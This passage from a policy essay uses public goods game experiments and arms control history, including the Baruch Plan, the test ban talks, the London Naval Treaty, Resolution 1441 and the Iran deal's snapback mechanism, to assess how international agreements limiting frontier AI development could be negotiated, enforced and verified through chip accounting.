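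A single contribution doesn't show why a person gave. Someone who gives 10 tokens might do so whatever the others give, or only because they expect the others to give 10 as well. Researchers separate these motives with the strategy method, in which people state in advance what they would give for each amount that others might give.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, applied this method to the game above with 44 students in Zurich. Each student first chose a single contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens. A die selected one student in each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three gave the single amounts they had chosen. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the fourth student gave whatever their table listed for an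 average of 6. Every entry could therefore affect real earnings. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 13, or about 30%, were free riders, who entered zero in every row. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and gave less beyond that, and the remaining three followed other patterns. Only four students matched the others exactly. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did, and only 11.9% of their entries were higher than the amount the others gave.

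The Swiss study sampled only 44 students from one city, but replications support its main result. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications covering more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, while very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did. The mix of the remaining types can vary by country. A replication in Russia by Herrmann and Thöni (2009), listed in FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found about the same share of conditional cooperators as the Swiss study but a different distribution of the other types.

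### Why cooperation decays

When people play a public goods game repeatedly, their contributions usually fall. Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this happens because some players free ride and others only partly match what the group gives. Suppose four players start by giving 10 tokens each, and each then gives 90% of what the others gave on average in the previous round. Their contributions drop to 9, then 8.1, and after ten such steps to about 3.5, even though the group has no free riders. If one of the four gives nothing from the start, the other three's contributions fall much faster, from 10 to 6, 3.6 and 2.2.

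This explanation assumes that experience does not change how people respond to one another. Some evidence supports this assumption. After the experiment, the students filled in the table again and gave nearly the same answers, though this time no money depended on their answers.

The same thing could happen to informal restraint among AI developers. If each developer bases its level of caution on that of the others but falls slightly short, standards will decline even if nobody intends to cheat. A fixed limit would prevent this, provided the developers kept to it.

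### Conditions that bind

Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, used 195 participants in Heidelberg to test an arrangement much like the registrar in the earlier example. They played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, every player had 10 points and gave either all or none of them. Each contribution gave every group member 6 points, including the contributor.

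In some groups, each player chose whether to contribute. In the others, each player chose one of six conditions, ranging from "contribute in any case" through "contribute only if at least two others do" to "contribute in no case". A computer then found the largest set of players whose conditions were all met and made those players contribute.

The conditions change what a player gains by withdrawing. If all five players contribute, each ends the round with 30 points. In the ordinary game, a player who stops contributing gets 34 and leaves the others with 24. If all five have chosen to contribute only when the other four all do, one withdrawal cancels every contribution, and everyone ends with 10 points.

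Contributions were similar under both systems in the early rounds and then diverged. Over the last ten rounds, players gave 93% of the time with binding conditions and 60% without them. In a second version, each player had a 20% chance of gaining nothing from the project, and nobody knew who those players were. Among players who benefited, the rates were 81% with binding conditions and 53% without them.

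Binding conditions could also make cooperation fragile. In the version with hidden types, contributions collapsed in the final rounds, more sharply than in the ordinary game. Reischmann attributes this partly to players who tried to free ride and so cancelled everyone else's contribution, and partly to groups that had not settled on a stable set of conditions. An AI pause that ended as soon as any one party left would have the same weakness.

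*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) also reports significantly higher contributions with binding conditions than without, in both kinds of setting. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) reports less favourable results from a later test, in which players could promise any amount on condition that the group's total reached a level they named. When players knew one another's payoffs, the mechanism again raised contributions, and almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, meaning that no other outcome would have made one player better off without making another worse off. When they didn't know these payoffs, ordinary voluntary giving did just as well. Rivals in AI know little about how much the others value a pause, so their situation is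 probably closer to this second case.

In all these experiments, the computer carried out every promise. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, a theoretical study of countries that offer to match one another's emission cuts, concludes that if countries can go back on their offers, none of them makes any extra cuts.

### One common commitment or several separate ones

People are more cooperative than that theory predicts, even when nothing holds them to an agreement. *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports a negotiation experiment in Munich with 500 participants. In the main version, the four players in each group differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from the project. They chose whether to join the negotiation, had three minutes to exchange proposals, and then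 decided how much to give.

Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three forms of negotiation. Under separate pledges, each participant chose how much to promise. Under a tailored package, participants negotiated a specific amount for each of them, and the package took effect only if all agreed. Under a uniform minimum, each participant proposed one amount for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all. This last rule makes each proposal a conditional offer, because a participant who proposes a high amount never has to give more than the others are bound to give.

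In some groups the computer enforced the agreements, and in others players could break them without penalty. The table gives the averages as percentages of the amount that would have been best for the group, counting players who stayed out of the negotiation.

| Form of negotiation | Promised, enforced | Given, enforced | Promised, not enforced | Given, not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pledges | 40% | 45% | 65% | 34% |
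| Tailored package | 33% | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| Uniform minimum | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% |

The uniform minimum without enforcement did better than either separate pledges or the tailored package with enforcement. Enforcement raised contributions by 31 percentage points under the uniform minimum, 14 under the tailored package and 11 under separate pledges. When players made separate pledges without enforcement, they promised nearly twice as much as they gave.

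With enforcement, only 43% of the groups negotiating a tailored package reached an agreement, though those that did committed to 87% of the best amount on average. Groups struggled to agree because many packages would have benefited everyone, and each player preferred one in which the others gave more. Fearon's bargaining model describes the same problem, in which states that all want a deal hold out over which deal to choose. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four players identical, equal shares became an obvious solution, and the tailored package did as well as the uniform minimum. Lack of time was not the main problem, since most participants said afterwards that they had not needed more.

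A single cap on training compute would be a uniform commitment in this sense, while separate limits for each country would be a tailored package. The experiment gives a reason to start with the single cap. But because the least ambitious proposal applies to everyone, one unwilling party can weaken the cap until it restricts almost nothing. For climate policy, Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest starting with a club of major countries and bringing in the others later. A club would not help with frontier AI if the unwilling party were the United States or China.

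These results also bear on prediction 6, that parties accept automatic penalties less readily. About as many players joined the negotiations with enforcement (82% to 88%, depending on the form) as without it (83% to 89%). However, the computer never accused anyone falsely, and no majority could impose a commitment on a participant who had not agreed to it, so the main reasons to object under prediction 6 were absent.

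In *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, players represented high and low emitters, and some could make side deals before the full negotiation. These early commitments did not necessarily promote cooperation, and they widened the gap between what the two types demanded. Early, unconditional cuts by high emitters helped groups reach the overall target efficiently, but each type also tended to demand more for itself as the other conceded more. A leading AI power that slowed down first might therefore help the talks, but its rival might offer less in return. Because the side deals were promises to cooperate rather than refusals, they provide little evidence on prediction 2, about red lines.

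### Punishment and outsiders

In some experiments, players themselves decide whether to create a body that punishes free riders. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) begins by showing that self-interested players may create such a body even if it covers only some of them. In the four-player game described above, three players who forced one another to give everything would each end with 24 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave. The fourth player, outside the body, would get 44.

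In the experiment, players set up such bodies, and cooperation and group earnings rose, though success was not guaranteed. Players were less willing to tolerate outsiders than the theory implies. In an earlier version of the paper, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2006) report that players were unwilling to set up a body that let some people free-ride. They apparently preferred to do worse themselves than to let others profit from their restraint.

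Models that count only material payoffs may therefore overestimate how readily parties will accept a partial agreement. A government might reject an AI limit that would make its own country safer if the limit left out a weaker rival, because the rival would benefit without giving anything up. A demand that every frontier developer take part could come from objections to such free-riding as well as from fear of losing the lead.

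In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023), players knew the group's exact total contribution but had only unreliable signals of what each member gave. They could commit in advance to punishing the whole group if it missed a target. Players cooperated more under this rule than with no punishment or with punishment aimed at individuals. The result fits the part of prediction 6 that says automatic penalties deter breaches, but the comparison did not include a penalty that required a new vote.

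### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

In the games described so far, each contribution does the same amount of good. Many arguments for AI limits instead assume a threshold beyond which the risk of catastrophe rises sharply. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studied such a threshold with 400 students in Magdeburg, who played once in groups of ten.

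Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding. Some groups knew both the threshold and the loss. For others, the loss was uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both were. The table gives average numbers of chips per group.

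| What was uncertain | Proposed | Pledged | Bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

The payoffs explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, a student who expects the others to buy 15 chips each can complete the total by spending €6, and would lose €15 by buying nothing. With an uncertain threshold, the group needs expensive chips to get beyond 100. Each of these lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 return, the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to all ten members together, so the group should buy it, but no individual has a selfish reason to.

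When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer. This qualifies prediction 5, which says that some offers reveal little unless costly action backs them. The pledges cost nothing in any of the groups, yet they predicted behaviour well when keeping them was in each student's interest.

Reducing uncertainty about the threshold helps only if very little remains. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a follow-up by Barrett and Dannenberg in which 80% of groups avoided the loss when the threshold was known to be 150. When it lay between 145 and 155, 40% did, and when it lay between 140 and 160, none did.

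Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning partway through a game could restore cooperation. They put 240 people into groups of six, who played for ten rounds and would lose 90% of their remaining money if the group gave too little. Some groups knew that they needed to give $120. The rest knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these groups received a more precise range.

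After a warning that the threshold was between $108 and $132, groups gave significantly more in the second half than groups without a warning. Seven of these ten groups gave at least $120, compared with three of ten without a warning and nine of ten that knew the threshold from the start. With so few groups, the difference between seven and three could be due to chance. A warning with a wider range, $84 to $156, had no significant effect.

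Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be to become catastrophically dangerous, and estimates vary far more widely than the ranges in these experiments. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states that fear a large enough catastrophe are willing to pause if the others do. The experiments suggest that this fear may not be enough to make them pause when each can believe that one more step is probably safe. Negotiators could write an exact compute limit into a treaty without knowing where the danger begins.

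### What surveys on AI would need to ask

Public opinion could affect which AI agreements governments can ratify, but general questions about support for limits leave out the conditions people attach to their answers. If pollsters ask "Should the government pause the development of more powerful AI?", people who say yes may want their country to pause alone or may assume that China would pause too. Some who say no might change their minds if inspectors could check China's compliance.

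A survey modelled on the strategy method would ask each respondent whether their country should pause if no other country does, if its main rival promises to, and if its main rival pauses and inspectors can confirm it. The difference between the first two answers would measure how much a rival's promise matters, and the difference between the last two would measure the added value of confirmed compliance. General support for AI limits is not evidence of either effect. The survey would still be weaker than a laboratory experiment in one respect, because respondents lose nothing by claiming to be more cooperative than they are.

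### Differences from real negotiations

The students in Zurich earned about $21 on average, and the participants in Munich about $24. A person who gives up a few dollars to be fair might not give up a decisive military advantage. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people care about what others do than evidence of how much governments would care.

The players also had simpler problems to solve. In most of the games, though not the main Munich experiment, they had equal resources and faced the same payoffs. The researchers explained the rules in advance and often checked that everyone understood them. Governments considering an AI limit may disagree about what counts as a breach, how far ahead a rival is and whether the danger is real.

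Most importantly, players usually could not hide a breach for long, because in the repeated games they typically learned what the group had done after each round. The researchers therefore did not test how cooperation changes when cheating goes unnoticed for months, which leaves prediction 1, about fast detection, without a direct test. Inspection did not expose anything a rival could exploit, which is the situation in prediction 4. Prediction 3 is also untested, because none of these researchers varied how long an agreement would bind the players.

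## What past arms control talks show about penalties, inspection and force

Arms control negotiators have had to deal with hidden breaches and intrusive inspections, which the laboratory games left out. Governments argued mainly over penalties in the Baruch Plan, over proof in the nuclear test ban talks, over rivals outside the agreement in the London Naval Treaty, and over who could decide on war in a UN resolution on Iraq. The 2015 Iran deal raised most of these disputes at once.

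### The Baruch Plan (1946)

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That June its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a new UN commission that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear plant in the world, and license and inspect the rest. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after this system was working and penalties for violations were in place.

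Baruch refused to accept a ban without inspection and penalties, because earlier renunciations without them had failed. He also refused to let any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council use its veto to protect a violator from punishment, because there would be little time to debate a response. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

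Baruch himself added this demand. An earlier American draft had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to *Negotiating International Control*, a history by the US Department of Energy. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Under his draft treaty, described in the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, states would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Measures to check compliance would come afterwards. The United States would therefore have given up its bombs before anyone could look for a secret Soviet programme. Baruch's plan would have put the first risk on the Soviet Union, which would have opened its mines and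 plants to foreigners while the United States still had bombs.

The dispute with Gromyko over penalties was more about who would decide on them than about whether there should be any. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947) show that in February 1947 he told the Council that violators must not go unpunished and that it could impose sanctions on them. But he insisted that all five permanent members would have to agree. He had already accepted majority decisions for inspectors' routine work, according to Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*.

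Gromyko argued that removing the veto would violate the UN Charter and would treat the great powers as likely violators from the start. The Department of Energy notes that most members of the General Assembly were closer to the United States than to the Soviet Union, but in the Security Council the Soviet Union could veto anything it opposed. This fits prediction 6, that a party expecting to be outvoted has the most reason to resist automatic penalties.

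However, the veto may not have been the real obstacle. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and documents from his archive, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest that his diplomats were thinking about appearances. A scientific adviser warned them that October that their position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within a month Stalin had approved a call for permanent international inspection. With no treaty in sight, the call committed him to little, so under prediction 5 it reveals almost nothing.

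Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that the US administration was no more hopeful and had given up on international control by mid-1946. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several reasons would have been enough to cause it. If so, dropping the clause on the veto would not have saved the plan.

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council. Token debate continued into 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

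### The nuclear test ban talks (1958–1963)

In October 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending all nuclear tests. Countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States and Britain therefore demanded the right to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors each year.

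The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the next five years arguing about how many inspections to allow each year. The United States at first asked for 20 and had come down to seven by early 1963. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in 1961, and offered two or three in December 1962. It would not go higher because it regarded inspection as a cover for espionage. The United States would not go lower because it feared missing a secret test, and because two thirds of the Senate had to approve any treaty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also believed that American negotiators had hinted they would settle for about three, but the negotiators denied this.

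The difference between three and seven inspections could matter a great deal. Suppose a country hides five tests among 50 unexplained tremors in a year, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Better instruments could help as much as extra inspections. If seismologists could identify 30 of the tremors as earthquakes, three inspections among the remaining 20 would have a 60% chance. These figures are only illustrative, because real inspectors would choose the most suspicious sites.

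In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed leaving underground tests out of a nuclear test ban. The three governments then agreed in less than two weeks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It provides for no inspectors, since each party could watch for these tests from outside the others' territory. It also contains no penalties, and a party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

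The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not end the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China did not sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. A treaty banning all nuclear tests, with on-site inspections, opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force.

The talks support prediction 4, that even parties who favour a limit resist inspections that could expose secrets. But weapons designers in both countries wanted to go on testing, so the dispute over the number of inspections may have been a convenient reason to leave underground tests out of the deal. The evidence for prediction 2 is mixed. Firm positions on inspection prevented the larger deal, but the parties reached a smaller one by limiting only the tests they could already detect.

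### The London Naval Treaty (1930)

An agreement can also fail because of countries that never join it. At the London Naval Conference of 1930, the United States wanted a navy equal to Britain's, and Japan wanted 70% of American strength in cruisers. The compromise gave Japan about 60% of American strength in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. France refused to accept equality with Italy unless other powers guaranteed French security, and Italy refused anything less than equality. Both stayed out of the part of the treaty that limited these ships.

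Britain was willing to accept a limit alongside the United States and Japan, but not if France and Italy could build freely nearby. Article 21 of the treaty, often called the escalator clause, let a party exceed its limit if it believed that new ships built by a country not bound by the limits had materially affected its security. The party had to tell the others how much more tonnage it needed and why, but it didn't need to prove its case or win a vote. The others could then make proportionate increases in the same type of ship. If Britain added 10,000 tons of destroyers, for example, the United States could add 10,000 and Japan 7,000.

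Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The limits survived, but only until the treaty expired at the end of that year. The collapse was caused by Japan, a member of the agreement, rather than by outsiders. Many Japanese naval officers had always resented the lower ratio, and in 1934 their government gave notice that it would leave an earlier naval treaty signed in Washington. It then walked out of the talks on a replacement.

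In the Heidelberg experiment on binding conditions, one player's withdrawal could cancel everyone's contribution. The escalator clause avoided this by letting a party raise one limit in response to an outsider while the rest of the treaty stayed in force. The clause suited warships, which take years to build in shipyards that other countries can watch. Permission to catch up would help little if an outsider could gain a decisive lead before anyone noticed.

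### Resolution 1441 on Iraq (2002)

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq then kept inspectors out for almost four years. It agreed to readmit them in September 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

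The United States wanted a resolution authorising force if Iraq failed to comply. France and Russia refused any text that would let a breach lead to war without another decision by the UN Security Council. Under such a text, they would have lost their say over whether to go to war, and the United States could have judged for itself whether Iraq had complied.

On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. Inspectors had to report any failure to cooperate, and the Council would then meet "to consider the situation". The Council also reminded Iraq that it had warned of "serious consequences". The American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the other members that the text contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", and the British ambassador gave a similar assurance. But Negroponte added that if the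 Council failed to act, the resolution would not stop any member from enforcing earlier UN resolutions itself.

Both sides could vote for the same words because they interpreted them differently. France and Russia took a meeting to consider the situation to mean that the Council would decide, while the United States took it to mean that the Council would have a discussion.

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November. By March 2003 they had supervised the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range but had found no stocks of banned weapons, and some of their questions remained unanswered. The United States, Britain and Spain sought a second resolution but gave up when they could not get it through the Security Council. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. Britain argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force,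 so no new vote was necessary. After the invasion, an American-led search found no stockpiles.

The opponents of an automatic trigger got the wording they wanted, but that wording did not prevent the war. They would have needed the United States to promise explicitly not to use force unilaterally, and it would probably have refused.

### How the 2015 Iran deal reversed the veto

In 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The Western governments wanted strict limits on uranium enrichment, the process that produces fuel for reactors or, at higher levels, material for bombs. They also wanted UN sanctions to return quickly if Iran cheated. Iran wanted the sanctions lifted and insisted on keeping some enrichment. Russia objected to losing its veto, and two months before the deal its UN ambassador publicly ruled out any automatic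 return of sanctions.

The Security Council unanimously approved a solution called snapback in Resolution 2231. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another had seriously failed to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If that resolution failed for any reason, the old sanctions came back.

| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
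|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Keeping sanctions lifted |
| What the resolution needs | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Nine of 15 votes and no veto |
| Effect of a veto | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Effect of doing nothing | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

The voting rules stayed the same, but a veto now helped the accuser instead of the accused, because a single Western power could start the process and then veto any attempt to stop it.

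Russia gave up a public red line, and several features of the clause probably made this easier. The penalties would fall on Iran, not on Russia or China, which had both voted for the original sanctions and knew what would return. The arrangement would end after ten years, on 18 October 2025. Iran got relief from sanctions that were already hurting it, and stated in the deal that it would treat their return as grounds to stop meeting its commitments.

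The threat of snapback did not save the deal. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored American sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the agreed limits the following year. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback, but nearly all the other Security Council members said a country that had left the deal could not use it. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, a short step from the 90% typical of weapons. This is evidence against the claim in prediction 6 that automatic penalties deter more, but it is weak evidence because Iran was already under severe American sanctions and had less to lose from UN sanctions.

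### Strikes and snapback in 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, found Iran in breach of its obligations because of years of incomplete cooperation over undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. According to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of a later IAEA report, the agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

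Britain, France and Germany still had until October to use snapback. In August they offered to delay it by up to six months if Iran restored full inspections and agreed to talks with the United States, according to Reporter.gr's *Νέα πίεση στο Ιράν για το πυρηνικό πρόγραμμα*. An Iranian source said Iran would talk only if the United States guaranteed not to attack during the negotiations. The Europeans did not get the commitments they wanted and started the 30-day snapback process at the end of August.

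On 9 September, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities. Araghchi said the agreement would hold only while nobody took hostile action against Iran, including restoring sanctions, as Reporter.gr's *Αγάτσι (Ιράν): Απειλεί για ακύρωση της συμφωνίας με ΔΟΑΕ* reported. Ten days later, the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of 15 votes. Iran's top security body replied that restoring the sanctions would effectively suspend its cooperation with inspectors, according to TRT World's *Iran says it will halt cooperation with IAEA*. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed.

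The sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted a resolution calling for detailed reports on Iran's uranium.

Snapback thus worked as intended, since Russia and China could not stop it. But they reject the European move as legally invalid and argue that all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) quotes the Russian delegation as telling the Council that it had finished dealing with the Iranian nuclear issue.

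China and Russia could also still obstruct enforcement of the UN sanctions on Iran. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the committee overseeing the sanctions had no chair and could not work because Security Council members had not agreed on appointments. China and Russia had rejected all eight candidates for the panel of experts that was supposed to report violations. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, though 11 Council members supported the extension. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. The Western powers might set up their own monitoring team, as happened for North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

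A rule can therefore make a penalty automatic without ensuring that anyone carries it out. Under snapback, no state could veto the return of the sanctions, but officials still had to appoint a chair, choose experts and stop shipments, and Russia and China could block or ignore those steps.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June a ceasefire briefly revived diplomacy. *Vance hails ‘good foundation’ for Iran deal after direct talks* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that US Vice President JD Vance had announced, after direct talks in Switzerland, that Iran had agreed to let inspectors return. But the ceasefire collapsed, and inspectors did not get back into the bombed sites.

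In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran's ambassador called safe access to the bombed facilities "materially impossible" because of the strikes. The United States, Britain, France and Germany maintain that no technical obstacle remains. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran would submit to verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's statements suggest that it is withholding access partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

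Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported on 19 November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant. Inspectors have never seen another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA put Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms. It no longer knows where that material is and cannot confirm that Iran has kept it out of a weapons programme, though this does not show that Iran has diverted any.

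In its November report the IAEA asked Iran to readmit inspectors through "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Lebanon24's *رغم جهود الوسطاء... لا محادثات جدية مع إيران* reported in December that Iran and the United States were not holding serious talks. It said Iran wanted Washington to lift its sanctions and naval blockade first, while American officials said they would make no concessions just to start talks. Pezeshkian said that month that Iran was still willing to talk, but complained that those who claimed to favour dialogue had attacked it three times during negotiations, according to Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials* (2026). The two countries still exchange messages through Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump said in early December that the United States no longer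 needed an agreement, according to News' *Vance meets UAE and Qatari officials as Iran diplomatic contacts continue* (2026).

### When governments accepted automatic penalties

The table compares what each text provided for if a party broke the rules or, in the naval case, if an outsider built more ships.

| Case | Response | Who could start it | Who would bear it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
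| Baruch Plan | Punishment | A vote with no veto | Any state, great powers included | The Soviet Union refused |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Withdrawal | Any party | No penalty | Accepted |
| London Naval Treaty | Extra ships | Any party to the limits | No penalty | Accepted |
| Resolution 1441 | "Serious consequences" | Disputed | Iraq | Accepted with two readings |
| Iran deal | Return of sanctions | Any participant | Iran | Accepted for ten years |

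In these cases, the great powers accepted automatic sanctions only against a weaker state. When they set limits on one another, they relied on the right to leave or to build more. Each government could use that right alone, and it exposed nobody to punishment by a hostile majority. This supports the second half of prediction 6, that parties accept automatic penalties less readily. The cases don't clearly support the first half, on deterrence.

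Iran is a partial exception, because it accepted snapback although it had no veto and could expect to lose a vote. But it was already under sanctions, so snapback would restore those sanctions rather than add a new punishment. Neither the United States nor China is under UN sanctions that the other could offer to suspend, so an agreement between them could not copy this part of the Iran deal directly.

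### What force did to inspection

A threat of force got inspectors back into Iraq, but attacks interrupted inspections both there and in Iran. Inspectors left Iraq before the 1998 bombing and returned almost four years later, in 2002, when Iraq readmitted them under the threat of invasion. They left again before the 2003 invasion. In Iran, inspectors stopped work when the 2025 strikes began and left soon after the strikes ended. A year and a half after the strikes, they still have no access to the bombed sites.

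Part of the reason is practical, since inspectors cannot work safely in a war, and buried material is hard to count. Bombing also makes openness riskier for a government, because each site it declares to inspectors could become a target, the danger Coe and Vaynman describe. The attacks also led Iran to set a new condition for talks, a guarantee that it will not be bombed while they continue.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the ceasefire terms required it to accept some of the most intrusive inspections any country has faced. Force seems to have helped inspection when it ended in a settlement that required inspections, and to have harmed inspection otherwise.

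Supporters of the 2025 strikes can also point out that the attacks ruined or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. In The Times of Israel's *After Israeli, US strikes, Europeans hope snapback threats push Iran*, the analyst Jonathan Ruhe argued that fear of another attack was deterring Iran from going further. That may be true, but other governments now have fewer ways to check. The strikes delayed the programme for an uncertain length of time, but they also left those governments knowing less about it.

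Snapback, the return of sanctions on Iran, complicates the comparison because a penalty for refusing inspection can become a reason to refuse it. Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors after the strikes, agreed in Cairo to resume some of it, and abandoned that agreement after the sanctions returned. The strikes came first and did the most damage to inspection, but Iran might have honoured the Cairo agreement if the Europeans had delayed snapback.

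### How far the cases apply to AI

Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, and these are among the best known, not a random sample. Historians pay more attention to famous failures and crises than to quiet agreements that worked. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that even a well-documented episode such as the Baruch Plan is in some ways a single observation, because one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how the officials reasoned instead of relying on how the talks ended.

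These cases offer little evidence on two of the predictions. None isolates the effect of detection speed, the subject of prediction 1, although Baruch's argument about the 12 months shows that at least one negotiator thought it mattered. The evidence on prediction 3, about the length of deals, is mixed. The naval limits lasted six years and snapback ten, which might suggest that governments agree more easily to temporary arrangements. But the Partial Test Ban Treaty has no end date, and its parties settled it within days once they had agreed to leave out underground tests.

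The weapons also differ from AI in ways that mostly make AI harder to control. Other countries could photograph a warship, detect an atmospheric test and weigh enriched uranium, but a developer can copy a trained model in hours and leave no visible trace. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies lead AI development, while states controlled early nuclear technology. They also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but that AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful.

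## What AI verification research says can be checked

A trained model is easy to copy and hard to trace, so most verification research focuses on chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has many other uses and stored code takes up very little space, so both are harder to account for than AI chips. If inspectors can account for nearly all the chips and how they have been used, too little computing power is left for a prohibited project.

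### Two studies of verification

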